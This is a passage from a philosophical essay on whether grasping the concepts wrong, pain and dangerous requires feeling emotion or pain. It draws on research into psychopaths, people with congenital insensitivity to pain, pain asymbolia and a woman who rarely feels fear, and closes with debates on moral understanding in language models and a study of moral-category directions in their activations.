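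Larsen wrote that nobody had directly tested whether psychopaths' moral disapproval is generally weaker, but two existing results are relevant. In the study by Cima and colleagues, psychopaths gave nearly the same ratings as other men when asked how important it is to keep a promise or not to steal. This counts slightly against Larsen, although the ratings might have come from memory or a wish to please. In the study by Young and colleagues, psychopaths were more lenient than other prisoners, as Larsen would predict, but only about accidents. If their disapproval were generally weaker, they should also have been more lenient about deliberate harm. A defender could say that deliberate harm is so plainly wrong that everyone rates it at the bottom of the scale.

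A more basic objection is that people's sense of how wrong something is doesn't always follow the strength of their feelings. Larsen's own example is a driver who is furious about somebody's illegal left turn but admits, once calm, that it was trivial. If ordinary people can correct for feelings that are too strong, psychopaths may be able to correct for feelings that are too weak by remembering what assault does to people's lives. Even if they can't, underestimating how wrong assault is would be a mistake about assault. A doctor who underestimates the danger of measles may still understand DANGEROUS perfectly well. Whether the psychopaths' mistake is also a defect in their understanding of WRONG depends on how badly they rank acts by how wrong they are.

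As Larsen says, his account wouldn't apply to everyone with a high PCL-R score, because not all of them have weak emotions of every kind. To test it properly, researchers would first have to find people who do, and then study their moral judgements.

### Doubts about the evidence and the diagnosis

Sackris thinks that philosophers have been trying to explain an impaired capacity for moral judgement that psychopaths probably don't have. He argues that nobody has clearly shown such an impairment in two decades of research. One meta-analysis of imaging studies found reduced activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear and other emotions, but a later one that included 16 of the same publications didn't. In any case, if psychopaths and other people make the same judgements, a difference in their brains wouldn't by itself show that one group understands less.

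Sackris is right that the evidence for a severe impairment is poor, but he sometimes overstates how poor. He says that attempts to replicate Blair's result have failed "without exception" and lists five studies. One of these, by Cima and colleagues, used dilemmas instead of the moral/conventional task. Another, by Blair and colleagues in 1997, measured how much psychopaths sweated when they looked at pictures of crying faces. They sweated less than other men did, though they reacted normally to pictures of snakes and sharks. Larsen, who is also sceptical, says only that Blair didn't *fully* replicate the finding. Sackris also mentions a 2016 study by Fede and colleagues in which psychopaths were more likely than others to label words for wrong acts "not wrong".

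Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, especially with samples of 10 or 14. The meta-analysis is better evidence, and it is compatible with a small deficit but hardly with moral blindness. However, it can't correct for problems that many of the studies share. Some of these would hide a real deficit. Prisoners and patients have reasons to give respectable answers, and when the comparison group also consists of offenders, the results won't show any deficit that offenders have in common. Other problems could create the false appearance of a deficit. In the Dutch study by Cima and colleagues, for example, the average IQ of the seven psychopaths with a recorded score was 82, compared with 93 for the other offenders. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but in a study that did find worse moral judgement in psychopaths, a gap like this would be an obvious alternative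 explanation.

The checklist complicates every reading because many of its items concern conduct. Sackris quotes the psychologist Jarkko Jalava and colleagues, who worry that people with the diagnosis may be "united by nothing more than their moral transgressions". If so, researchers who compare high scorers with low scorers are comparing people who have behaved very badly with people who have behaved somewhat better, rather than testing how weak emotion affects moral understanding. Raising the threshold from 26 to 30 wouldn't solve this problem.

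Sackris also argues on theoretical grounds that we shouldn't expect to find somebody who is normal in every respect except that he can't make moral judgements. He thinks that people use the same general abilities to judge whether an act is wrong, whether a wine is good and whether a road is safe. If there is no separate faculty for moral judgement, nothing can damage moral judgement without also damaging the other kinds.

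The conclusion is too strong. The brain presumably has no special faculty for deciding whether milk has gone off, but people with the SCN9A form of CIP will be worse at it than others because they have no sense of smell, which is one of the things this general ability uses. Similarly, someone might reason well but get less information from other people's distress, and so do worse only on moral questions where distress matters. Sackris would answer that someone with dulled emotions should then also have trouble choosing lunch. This is a good reply to those who say that psychopaths have dulled emotions in general, but not to those who, like Blair, think psychopaths mainly have trouble responding to other people's suffering.

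### What a psychopath takes from his victim

Levy considers whether psychopaths are to blame for their crimes. He argues that even if they understand what morality requires, they aren't doing quite the same thing as other people who commit the same crimes.

Levy's first argument concerns how psychopaths come to know that an act is wrong. According to one explanation, which *Psychopaths and blame* calls popular but highly controversial, they lack the empathy needed to see that a victim's suffering is a reason not to hurt him, regardless of what any authority says. Levy supposes that a psychopath might still learn the rules another way, such as by listening to what people condemn. Such a psychopath knows that he is doing wrong when he hurts someone, but he doesn't properly appreciate what it is to cause another person pain, so his act expresses less contempt than the same act by someone who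 does.

Levy's second argument is about the concept PERSON. Killing a person is worse than killing a mouse partly because a person has plans, remembers her past and cares how her life will go. Levy thinks that someone can intend this distinctive harm only if he understands what it is to be a person and why it is valuable. He believes that psychopaths have a limited capacity for mental time travel, the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future. Someone who barely thinks of himself as having a future may not understand the harm of taking away someone else's future.

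This moves the supposed deficit away from the concept WRONG. A psychopath could have mastered that concept and still misunderstand some of the things that make acts wrong, just as an accountant might understand FRAUD very well but know little about the market in which a particular fraud took place. This would also explain why he does well on trolley problems, which only require him to know that five deaths are worse than one.

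The argument needs better evidence than it has. The PCL-R includes a lack of realistic long-term goals, but someone may fail to plan because he is impulsive, not because he can't imagine next year. Some psychopaths run frauds that last for years and depend on knowing what their victims hope for. A man who persuades a widow to hand over her savings by describing the retirement she could have must have some idea of what a future is worth to her. Levy could say that the man knows this only in the way Prinz's Mary knows about morality. But that would raise again the question of whether someone who knows what a thing is worth to others, and uses that knowledge skilfully, still needs a feeling to understand it.

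## The concepts of pain and danger without pain or fear

The woman at the stove, who has CIP, has never felt pain, but she can be frightened or grief-stricken, and she cares what happens to her hands. It is harder to say exactly what a swindler fails to feel when he takes a widow's savings, or whether he needs to feel it to understand what he is taking.

Her condition has different implications for the concepts PAIN, HARMFUL and DANGEROUS, which people tend to confuse. Something is harmful if it injures people or otherwise makes them worse off, and dangerous if it is likely to. A vaccination hurts but isn't harmful, and people can breathe in harmful asbestos dust without feeling pain. A loose roof tile is dangerous even if it never falls on anyone. A child who feels pain can learn something about all three concepts at once by touching a hot stove, but a child with CIP has to learn about them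 separately.

### What people with CIP know about pain

*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes six children aged 4 to 14 from three families in northern Pakistan. None of them had ever felt pain or knew what it felt like. They could feel a doctor squeezing their Achilles tendons or taking blood, but didn't find it unpleasant. Yet the older ones knew which actions ought to hurt, and acted as if they were in pain after football tackles.

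When a boy who cannot feel pain clutches his shin after a tackle, he has to choose the right tackles, even if he is only copying other players. If he wants a free kick, he is trying to make the referee believe that he feels a certain sensation. He is therefore thinking about pain, even if he relies on other people to fix which sensation that is. He has the concept PAIN if Burge's patient has the concept ARTHRITIS. His concept is third-personal, like Mary's concept of seeing red before she leaves the room. He thinks of pain as the sensation that makes people cry out and hold the part that hurts.

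In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) tested how much people with CIP know about other people's pain by comparing them with control subjects on three tasks.

| What participants judged | People with CIP compared with controls |
|---|---|
| Painful situations described in words | No difference in pain ratings |
| Facial expressions of pain | Very similar judgements |
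| Video clips of injuries, with no visible or audible reaction | Lower and more variable pain ratings, and weaker aversive emotion |

Hearsay helps most with the descriptions. Anyone who has grown up among people who feel pain will have heard that slamming a finger in a door is agony. Participants could see from the faces that somebody was suffering, but with the clips they had to work out from the injury alone how much it hurt. Most people can do this by remembering a similar injury of their own. People with CIP can often remember similar injuries too, but theirs didn't hurt.

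The low ratings might mean that the patients understand PAIN less well than other people, or only that they know less about injuries. A man who has never broken a bone may underestimate how much a broken wrist hurts, and we would call him ignorant about fractures, just as the blind participants who didn't group flamingos with pigs were ignorant about flamingos. Knowing how the patients respond to correction would help distinguish these possibilities. If a patient raises his rating after learning that the woman in the clip was screaming, then he lacked a fact about the injury and knew how to use it once he had it. The normal results with faces suggest that most of the patients would do this.

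However, the patients differed considerably. Those with more emotional empathy judged other people's pain to be greater, both from faces and from injuries. The controls' judgements showed no such relationship. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer conclude that people who don't experience pain normally can recognise it in others and empathise with it, but may greatly underestimate it unless they are empathetic enough, especially when the injured person shows no distress.

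This is plausible, but empathy could raise the ratings without improving anyone's knowledge. An empathetic patient might rate every clip higher because it upsets her more, or she may have learned more about pain by asking people more often where it hurts. Comparing how patients *rank* the injuries could help separate these explanations. If the empathetic patients know more, they should agree with the controls that a trapped finger hurts more than a grazed knee. If they are only more upset, they should give higher ratings without ranking the injuries any better.

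### Brain scans and borrowed suffering

On one popular theory, people understand someone else's pain by simulating it with their own pain pathways. People with CIP have no working pain pathways, so Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned 13 of them and 13 healthy controls. Both groups watched videos of injuries to parts of the body and of people's faces in pain (Jarrett 2009, *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*). In both groups, the videos activated the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, two regions that researchers associate with pain.

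Danziger and his colleagues took this as evidence against the simulation theory. They suggested that the activity reflects how upsetting the videos were. Grief and social exclusion also activate these regions, so the patients may have drawn on emotional suffering to understand physical pain.

A later experiment makes it harder to draw conclusions about pain from such scans. Researchers applied pressure that most people would find painful to two people with CIP. According to a passage quoted in NOI Group's *Hard to ignore*, the regions that painful stimuli usually activate responded normally in both, with no significant difference from the controls. The researchers explained that this activity probably reflects other senses, such as touch (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2016). Two people are too few to rule out a difference from the controls. But if these regions can respond when someone feels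 no pain, their response to a video doesn't show that the person watching thinks of the injury as painful.

In the 2009 study, more activity in the insula and mid-cingulate cortex went with more bodily arousal among the controls, but not among the patients. *Comment peut-on comprendre une douleur que l’on a jamais éprouvée ?*, an article in the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, adds that the patients had much less activity in certain visual areas when they saw someone in pain, as though they had to imagine an experience unknown to them.

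Empathy again mattered only among the patients. In patients who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire, the videos more strongly activated regions along the midline of the brain that help people take another person's perspective. Newton (2013), in *Walking a fine line*, identifies the questionnaire as the Balanced Emotional Empathy Scale and warns that people's descriptions of themselves on it can differ from how they react on a given occasion. The samples were also small. With 13 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.55 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the study could have missed a moderate correlation among the controls.

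In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, Marco Loggia, an outside researcher, asks how people can empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail, or how a man can understand menstrual pain. Men and dog owners have at least had other pains to go by. People with CIP have to rely on less similar experiences. Zhang and colleagues found that their five patients could feel itches and tickles and could recognise spicy food as hot, besides having painful emotions. So a patient might think of pain as a sensation in a definite place, like an itch, that is as hard to bear as grief. This would be a case of Blaiklock's dramatic imagination.

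People with congenital insensitivity to pain (CIP) may imagine pain quite inaccurately. The best judges of this would be the few who also have neuropathic pain, if it began late enough for them to remember what they used to imagine. If one of them said, "So that's what everybody meant", we could naturally say that she had gained a second, first-personal concept. If she also became better at judging other people's injuries, that would be a reason to say that she understood PAIN better than before.

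### Not knowing, not noticing and not being deterred

People with CIP know from their own experience that injuries are bad. All five adults in Zhang and colleagues' study had lost the ends of fingers or toes after minor injuries became infected. Two had no useful vision in one eye, and one had lost a leg below the knee. They had seen more harm to their own bodies than most people ever will. The only thing their concept HARMFUL could leave out is the badness of pain itself, and they know that other people suffer from pain.

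Young children are in a different position, because many injuries seem harmless to them until the effects appear. Cox, Sheynin and colleagues (2010), in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, describe three Bedouin sisters, aged 15, 5 and 3, who had burned themselves, broken bones and lost toes with little distress, and had pulled out their own teeth. A three-year-old who feels no pain from a broken arm has no obvious reason to mind it, because she doesn't yet know that it may heal crooked.

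DANGEROUS is more complicated, because people can get hurt for reasons that have nothing to do with how well they understand the concept. Suppose a man with CIP burns his mouth on some soup. He may not have known that very hot soup burns people. He may have known this but had no way of telling that *this* soup was too hot. Or he may have known it was too hot and drunk it anyway, because he was hungry and it wasn't going to hurt. Only the first explanation would clearly count against his understanding of DANGEROUS. An internalist might say the third does too, since the danger didn't deter him, but drinking the soup once doesn't show that he had no motive at all to avoid the danger.

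Clinical reports mostly record injuries such as burns. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain With Anhidrosis*, which describes a patient in Nepal, says that reduced pain perception impairs people's ability to protect themselves. This is certainly true, but that ability depends on what a person knows, notices and cares about. The patient had the form of CIP that often comes with intellectual disability, which makes it even harder to tell what the lack of pain contributes.

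The clearest evidence comes from people who don't notice danger in time. The five adults in Zhang and colleagues' study could feel large differences in temperature, but they couldn't tell when food was too hot, a problem a thermometer would have solved. Their intelligence and emotions were normal, so there is little reason to think that they didn't know hot food could burn them or didn't care. Zhang and colleagues recommend that people with this form of CIP check their hands, feet and joints for injuries every day and protect their eyes on windy days. This advice would be useless to anyone who didn't understand that injuries are worth finding.

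Other signs can partly replace pain. *Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans, 2024) quotes a report of a woman insensitive to pain who often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed an injury. People with the SCN9A form, who can't smell, don't get that warning. But *Null mutation in SCN9A in which noxious stimuli can be detected* (Ramirez, Habib and colleagues, 2014) describes a patient with this form who could detect stimuli strong enough to damage tissue but felt no pain from them. Someone like this could learn to treat the sensation as a warning.

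The SCN9A child whom Cox, Sheynin and colleagues studied in Britain began biting her fingers at six months, when she was teething, and the injuries didn't distress her. By the age of five she had stopped, because people had "taught and reasoned with" her. If the reasons persuaded her, she probably understood that biting would damage her fingers and didn't want to damage them. That would be a good grasp of DANGEROUS for a five-year-old, and she would have acquired it without pain. But the report doesn't give the reasons, and she may just have obeyed. As with the girl and the kettle, someone could have tested this by telling her that she was allowed to bite her fingers again.

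The girl also got upset at the sight of blood. She may have learned this from watching adults, but blood could still do some of what pain does for other children by alerting her at once that something was wrong. It didn't help with injuries that don't bleed. When she was four, she broke a bone in her foot, and the foot turned red. The doctors understood what a fracture was, but they too relied on pain as a sign of one. Because she didn't seem to be in pain, they mistook the fracture for a skin infection, and weeks passed before they X-rayed it.

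The most worrying case is the boy who first drew the attention of Cox, Reimann and colleagues. At ten, he was performing street theatre in Pakistan, putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off the roof of a house. The researchers treat him as someone who failed to learn to avoid severe risks.

That could mean he didn't know that jumping off a roof was dangerous. But he must have known that his act impressed people, and probably that it impressed them because they thought he should be in agony. It seems at least as likely that he knew about the danger and discounted it. Adults often warn children that something will hurt. Those warnings had always been false for him, which gave him some reason to suspect that adults were wrong about roofs too. If so, he may have confused DANGEROUS with PAINFUL, or distinguished them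 but misjudged how much harm a fall would do. He may also have jumped for the same reasons other thirteen-year-old boys do. The researchers never examined him, so we don't know which explanation is right.

His recklessness can't result simply from feeling no pain, because other people with CIP don't all behave as he did. In the Turkish family described in *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region*, the boy who was burned at fifteen months was also restless and had fractured his skull several times by tapping his head. A relative had similar problems. But the boy's aunt, who had the same genetic deletion and also felt no pain, had no history of fractures or self-injury, though her joints were damaged. Perhaps she was calmer by temperament or had more careful parents.

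The reports give good evidence that people with CIP notice danger too late, and some evidence that pain-free children are harder to deter. They give hardly any evidence that adults with CIP don't know what is dangerous, but nobody seems to have tested directly whether they do. A test would need unfamiliar situations, since a patient may just remember that stoves are dangerous. It would also need to separate danger from pain, for example by including carbon monoxide, which kills painlessly, and the painful but harmless electric shock from a novelty pen. Someone who thought of danger as whatever makes other people cry out would get both wrong.

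People learn less about danger from pain than one might assume. Most people learned about the dangers of cliffs, bleach, pylons and deep water by believing what their parents told them, rather than by being hurt. The woman at the stove learned about these dangers in the same way as her neighbours, but unlike them, she also had to learn about stoves by being told.

### Pain that doesn't matter

Doctors used to distinguish differently between not feeling pain and not minding it. Nagasako (2003) explains that people with abnormal sensory nerves now count as *insensitive* to pain, but many of them would once have counted as *indifferent* to it. Cox, Reimann and colleagues first diagnosed the Pakistani families with indifference because their nerves looked normal. They changed the diagnosis because indifference suggests that someone detects pain but isn't bothered by it, and these children didn't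 detect it.

People with pain asymbolia seem to feel pain without being bothered by it. According to Gerrans, they have damage to the posterior insula and report pain, often intense, but it doesn't distress them and they don't try to avoid its cause. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described such patients in the 1920s and 1930s. When the investigators pricked, pinched or struck one woman, she reacted weakly or not at all and never tried to get away.

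Gerrans also quotes a report on six patients that is more relevant to danger. None of them withdrew from painful stimuli or reacted normally to threatening gestures, and five didn't react to verbal threats. They seemed unconcerned about this and unable to learn to protect themselves.

People with CIP don't have the sensation of pain but can still be alarmed by a raised fist, whereas the patients with asymbolia had the sensation and weren't alarmed. This suggests that caring what happens to one's body may matter more for avoiding danger than being able to feel pain. Gerrans says that people with CIP, like those with asymbolia, have no motivation to avoid painful stimuli. This is right if it means that pain doesn't motivate them, but they can still want to avoid injury, as the British girl who disliked blood presumably did.

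It doesn't follow that the six patients failed to understand DANGEROUS. They may have known that a raised fist was dangerous and not cared, or they may have assumed that a doctor wouldn't hit them. They had probably felt ordinary pain before their brains were damaged, so there is no particular reason to doubt that they understood PAIN.

The cause of asymbolia matters here. On one view, patients have lost the emotional part of pain and kept the sensory part. Colin Klein proposes instead that the pain no longer feels like theirs. If Klein is right, a patient might understand that a knife is dangerous to people without feeling that the danger concerns him. He should then still warn his daughter about the knife. If the patient has instead lost emotional responses to injury more generally, he might not warn her. Gerrans thinks neither account is quite right as it stands and tries to reconcile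 them. On his theory, the brain normally attributes signals of damage to a self that it has to protect, and asymbolia disrupts this attribution at a basic bodily level.

Asymbolia is also weak evidence for a necessary link between minding pain and avoiding it. Gerrans mentions patients who had lobotomies for chronic pain. The pain no longer troubled them afterwards, but they still flinched from painful stimuli, sometimes more than before. So a person can evidently pull his hand away from a hot stove without thinking he has any reason to.

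### A woman who is hardly ever afraid

Patient S.M.'s experience has been almost the opposite of that of the woman at the stove. A rare genetic disease has destroyed most of her amygdala on both sides of the brain, and she hardly ever feels afraid. She has normal intelligence and feels other emotions, such as anger, sadness and happiness. She is one of the closest real cases to Goldie's Irene, the ice scientist who knew all about danger before she first felt fear.

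*The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes several attempts to frighten S.M., a woman with damage to both amygdalae. For years she had told the researchers that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. In an exotic pet shop, she held a snake for more than three minutes and said, "This is so cool!" She asked 15 times whether she could touch a larger snake, although an employee kept telling her that the larger ones weren't safe and could bite. Somebody had to stop her from touching a tarantula. She never rated her fear above 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. She also led a group of strangers through a haunted house, where she frightened an actor dressed as a monster by poking the actor in the head.

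When the researchers asked her why she wanted to touch something she knew was dangerous, she said she was curious. This looks like a clear case of knowing about a danger and not being deterred by it. But the employee had just told her the snakes were dangerous, so the case is weak evidence that she could have worked that out herself.

There is better evidence that she understands fear. While watching ten frightening film clips, she felt little or no fear, but she remarked that most people would probably be scared. Earlier, Adolphs, Tranel and colleagues (1995) found in *Fear and the Human Amygdala* that her verbal knowledge of fear was largely intact, and that she could describe suitable situations for the word "afraid". So she seems to know which things people fear, which a neo-sentimentalist would closely connect with understanding DANGEROUS.

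She was much worse at recognising fear in faces. Adolphs and colleagues asked her and 12 people with other brain damage to rate how strongly various faces expressed an emotion. Her ratings of frightened faces were five standard deviations below the others' average. It seems more likely that the damage to her amygdala affects how she processes faces than that people have to feel an emotion to recognise it. Her ratings of surprised faces were just as far below average, and her ratings of angry faces were three standard deviations below it, although she does feel anger. People with CIP judge faces in pain normally, despite never having felt pain.

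Her life outside the laboratory raises more doubt about her grasp of danger. People have held her up at knifepoint and gunpoint, and she was nearly killed in an act of domestic violence. Feinstein and colleagues say that she has great difficulty detecting looming threats and learning to avoid dangerous situations. They think this difficulty has very probably contributed to her bad experiences, though she also lives in a poor, high-crime area, where other people may have had similar experiences.

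The adults who can't tell when soup is too hot lack a sensation that would give them the information. S.M. can see the man coming towards her as well as anyone can, so if she doesn't recognise that he is dangerous, that seems stronger evidence that she doesn't fully understand DANGEROUS. But fear may only direct people's attention to threats and make them respond faster. If S.M. could pick out the dangerous man in a photograph, given plenty of time, her problem would be failing to notice danger. If she still couldn't, or couldn't explain what made him dangerous, it would be fairer to conclude that she doesn't fully understand the concept.

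S.M. can feel fear in some circumstances. *Extreme fear experienced without the amygdala* (Jarrett, 2013) reports that when she inhaled carbon dioxide for an experiment, she groped for the mask within seconds and cried for help. According to a news article on the Hurlemann Lab's website, two other patients with the same disease and 12 healthy people also took part, and the gas frightened the patients too. In this respect, S.M. has felt something like Irene's first fear on the ice. It would be worth asking her whether she now thinks differently about snakes. If Goldie is right, she might say that she finally sees what is dangerous about them, whereas if Blaiklock is right, she should have learned mainly what panic feels like.

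Feinstein and colleagues also asked S.M. to record her emotions several times a day for three months. All 156 times she answered, she gave the lowest possible rating to six of the fifty words on the list. Four were words for fear or nervousness, and the other two were "guilty" and "ashamed". She may have done nothing during those months to feel guilty about, and the researchers had no comparable records from healthy people. But she has never been convicted of a crime, and nobody has suggested that she doesn't understand WRONG. People who attribute a psychopath's misconduct to his lack of guilt would need to explain why S.M. behaves so differently.

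### Threats and punishments in psychopathy

Psychopaths feel pain but are slow to learn from it. *The Cluelessness of the Psychopath*, from the Association for Psychological Science, says that they have great difficulty learning to avoid electric shocks and loud noises. So feeling pain, which children with CIP can't do, isn't enough by itself to teach people to avoid things. They also have to connect the pain with its cause, remember the connection and respond to it next time.

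One common explanation is that psychopaths are fearless, and another is that they don't pay enough attention to things that would otherwise frighten them. In 2016 Hoppenbrouwers and colleagues therefore distinguished detecting a threat from feeling afraid of it. A man who doesn't notice a stranger reaching for a knife will be calm, but so will a man who notices and isn't frightened. Only the second man is fearless in the sense that matters to Goldie and Blaiklock.

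Patrick Sylvers, Patricia Brennan and Scott Lilienfeld tested 88 boys aged 7 to 11 with troubled histories at home and at school. They measured how long the boys took to become aware of faces that appeared too briefly for them to notice consciously at first. Boys with more psychopathic traits had trouble automatically processing fearful and disgusted faces.

This suggests that some of them notice signs of danger late, but it is little evidence of what they understand. A boy who takes slightly longer to see a frightened face may know exactly what it means once he has seen it. A frightened face is also a sign of distress, so the result fits Blair's theory about distress as well as it fits a theory about danger. If inattention were the whole problem, teaching such children to look for emotional cues should help, but the Association for Psychological Science says that this approach hasn't been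 especially successful.

The same article claims that psychopaths' weak response to frightening punishments makes it very hard for parents to teach them right from wrong. This may be true, but fear of punishment is a poor way to teach anybody the concept WRONG. A child who avoids hitting her brother only because she fears her father has learned that hitting is FORBIDDEN, or that her father is DANGEROUS.

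### Learning about danger from other people

If adults with CIP do understand DANGEROUS, that would refute the view that only people who have felt pain can master the concept. It wouldn't refute emotional experientialism in either its specific or its general form, because people with CIP have felt fear and care about things that injuries would take away from them. An experientialist should therefore expect them to understand danger about as well as anyone else.

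CIP might still help to decide what *kind* of affect a person needs to understand danger. People with CIP can see the point of avoiding a stove without having felt pain. But their cases don't show whether pain alone would be enough for a creature without fear, grief or any other emotion, because no patient described here feels pain without having any emotions.

People with CIP also depend on others more than most of us do. The British girl needed someone to reason with her about her fingers, and the older Pakistani children must have learned which tackles hurt by watching their friends. This dependence is compatible with understanding danger, since nearly everyone learns about poisons and electricity from other people too. But their success doesn't show that a person could have reached the same understanding alone.

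Suppose nobody on an island had ever felt pain. The islanders would still lose fingers and toes, and they would notice that people who put their hands in fires could no longer use them. If they survived, they would soon need the concepts HARMFUL and DANGEROUS, and they would teach their children to keep away from fires. They would have no use for PAIN, and if a sailor with toothache landed on the island, they might take some time to work out what was wrong with him.

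## What correct classification shows about artificial systems

The islanders would be slow to understand the sailor's toothache because nobody had ever described pain to them. A language model, a program trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, has presumably never had toothache, but its training text contains many descriptions of it. The model can call a stove dangerous or a theft wrong and give sensible reasons for both.

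Until recently only people could produce text like this, so readers tend to take it as a sign of a mind. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this effect linguistic pareidolia, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They want separate evidence for each capacity that people attribute to a system, though they don't claim that the impression is always wrong.

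For evaluative concepts, we need to ask whether a system classifies correctly, whether it understands what it is classifying, and whether it acts accordingly. A kitchen robot might correctly label a pan of hot oil "dangerous" and then carry it over a toddler's head. The robot may not understand the danger, it may understand the danger but plan a bad route, or its designers may never have connected the labels to the arm.

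### Rodogno's blind person

Raffaele Rodogno, a neo-sentimentalist, argued in 2016 that we can use the concept MORALLY WRONG correctly only if we have mastered the attribution of certain emotions. He compares it with the concept RED, which he takes to be partly constituted by the experience of seeing red. Semler (2025) sets out Rodogno's argument in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* in order to reject it.

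Rodogno gives the example of a blind person with a device that identifies the light frequency of anything she touches. She can make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make. But colours can also make people happy, tired or calm, and he thinks she can't grasp these connections because they depend on what the colours look like. Someone without moral emotions would likewise fail to grasp part of what wrongness involves.

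Michael Smith's blind speaker has similar equipment, but Smith used her only to show that reliability doesn't determine whether someone has mastered a concept. Rodogno identifies something the speaker would fail to grasp, but it seems rather minor, since we would hardly call someone confused about blue for not knowing that it is calming.

Rodogno's condition is also ambiguous. Mastering the attribution of an emotion might only require knowing when the emotion is appropriate, or it might require having felt it. Patient S.M., who is hardly ever afraid, could still tell that most people would find certain films scary. If that knowledge is enough, a system without feelings could in principle meet the condition. Semler takes Rodogno to require the experience, and she argues against that requirement.

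### Semler's reply

Semler says that Rodogno sets the bar for having a concept too high. The blind person can't make a few inferences, but it is implausible that she therefore lacks RED altogether, and people who argue about Mary in her black-and-white room seem to assume that she already has RED. This argument is convincing about possession, since Burge's patient has ARTHRITIS despite a bad inference about his thigh. But Rodogno could claim instead that the blind person hasn't *mastered* RED, which this part of Semler's reply wouldn't refute.

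She also holds that the inferences are possible. The blind person can learn that blue calms people, find out why by studying the brain, and perhaps work out some connections alone, for example by guessing that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red. Real blind adults reason about colours in much the same way. A system without feelings might likewise learn that someone who betrays a friend should feel worse than someone who forgets a birthday. This raises the same question as the emotionless creature who can explain why people should fear stoves, namely whether the system would grasp the connection or only know about it.

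Rodogno also assumes that an agent without moral emotions would misuse MORALLY WRONG. Semler thinks this may be an open empirical question. She also appeals to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that function exactly as humans do but have no experiences. By stipulation, a zombie would use WRONG just as its human counterpart does, so the example doesn't show that engineers could build anything similar. It also won't persuade someone who thinks a zombie only appears to use concepts. The empirical point is more useful because actual systems can provide evidence about it.

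PAIN is the hardest concept for Semler's view. Suppose an agent has every part of the concept except the first-person part, so it doesn't know what pain feels like. It knows that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes people's behaviour. Semler thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations and how to fulfil them.

Correct classification may be enough for knowing that one shouldn't hurt people. But obligations often depend on how much something hurts, and people with congenital insensitivity to pain (CIP) underestimated this when they saw injuries without seeing anyone react. Semler quotes Dror's remark that what matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, "rather than what exactly the hurt feels like". An agent that has never felt pain needs another way to find out how much something hurts. Testimony is one way. For example,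 a nurse who has never had a kidney stone can learn from her patients that kidney stones are extremely painful.

### Hills's six abilities

An agent might follow a moral rulebook perfectly and understand none of it. To say what understanding adds, Semler uses six abilities that Alison Hills listed in 2009. Suppose it is wrong to read a friend's diary because the diary is private. Someone who understands why it is wrong can:

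1. follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong
2. explain why in their own words
3. conclude that reading the diary is wrong, or probably wrong, from the fact that it is private
4. draw a similar conclusion about a similar case, such as a friend's text messages
5. give privacy as the reason, when told that reading the diary is wrong
6. give the corresponding reason in the similar case

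Memorising a verdict about diaries would not be enough to pass the parts about text messages. The list also tests whether a person can infer the verdict from the reason and the reason from the verdict, whereas a sorting task tests only verdicts.

Semler says that none of the six abilities requires consciousness, because they consist in reasoning and in applying moral concepts to new situations. It's hard to see which of them would. A critic can more plausibly argue that moral understanding takes more than these six abilities. According to Sliwa, people can know that an act is wrong without being able to explain why, and feelings give us a fuller conception of what makes it wrong. Semler replies that, on Sliwa's own account, feelings are only one of several ways to gain moral understanding.

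But Semler concedes that an agent without consciousness might not *fully* grasp what makes acts wrong. She argues only that it could understand enough to be a moral agent, one that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. So even if she is right, it doesn't follow that such an agent could master WRONG.

### Véliz's moral zombies

In 2021, Carissa Véliz called algorithms moral zombies. In her view, they can't respond to moral reasons or be autonomous, because they aren't sentient. A moral agent has to "feel the pull" of the reasons that move it. When people consider doing something, imagining the pleasure or pain it might cause motivates them. Véliz thinks a moral agent must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are, though it needn't have felt every kind of pain.

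Semler replies that people often understand the moral significance of things they have never experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one. We can't imagine what an octopus's suffering is like, but we understand why causing it is wrong. And having been sad doesn't entitle anyone to say they know what depression is like.

These examples work well against specific emotional experientialism but are much weaker against Véliz, whose requirement is general, because everybody who has worried about octopuses has felt some pain. Semler admits this, and says that the possibility of moral understanding without any consciousness is somewhat speculative. She then asks her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and how having felt pain would help with the rest of morality. Véliz can answer part of this, since she thinks experiencing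 pleasure and pain makes agents care.

Semler responds that an agent can have desires without feelings. On a popular theory, a desire is whatever combines with a belief to produce action. An agent that believed it was right to help a stranger, and wanted to do what was right, would then help for a moral reason. If this theory is correct, the response avoids the problem of motivation. Whether any existing system has desires in this sense is a further question, and Semler isn't committed to saying that current systems even have concepts.

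### Moral categories inside language models

A language model converts the text it receives into long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can look for a *direction* in these numbers, a pattern that texts on one subject fit better than other texts. If a model had only a crude signal for things people disapprove of, a single direction should cover all of morality.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models using Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each category, they computed a direction from about 200 short scenarios and used it to score hand-labelled Reddit posts. In the seven models trained only to predict text, every category was separated from a baseline of mere social norms by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. The further training that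 turns such a model into an assistant strengthened some of these separations and weakened others, but didn't create them.

When Yu and colleagues added one of these directions to a model's activations, the model's answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. This happened in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and category.

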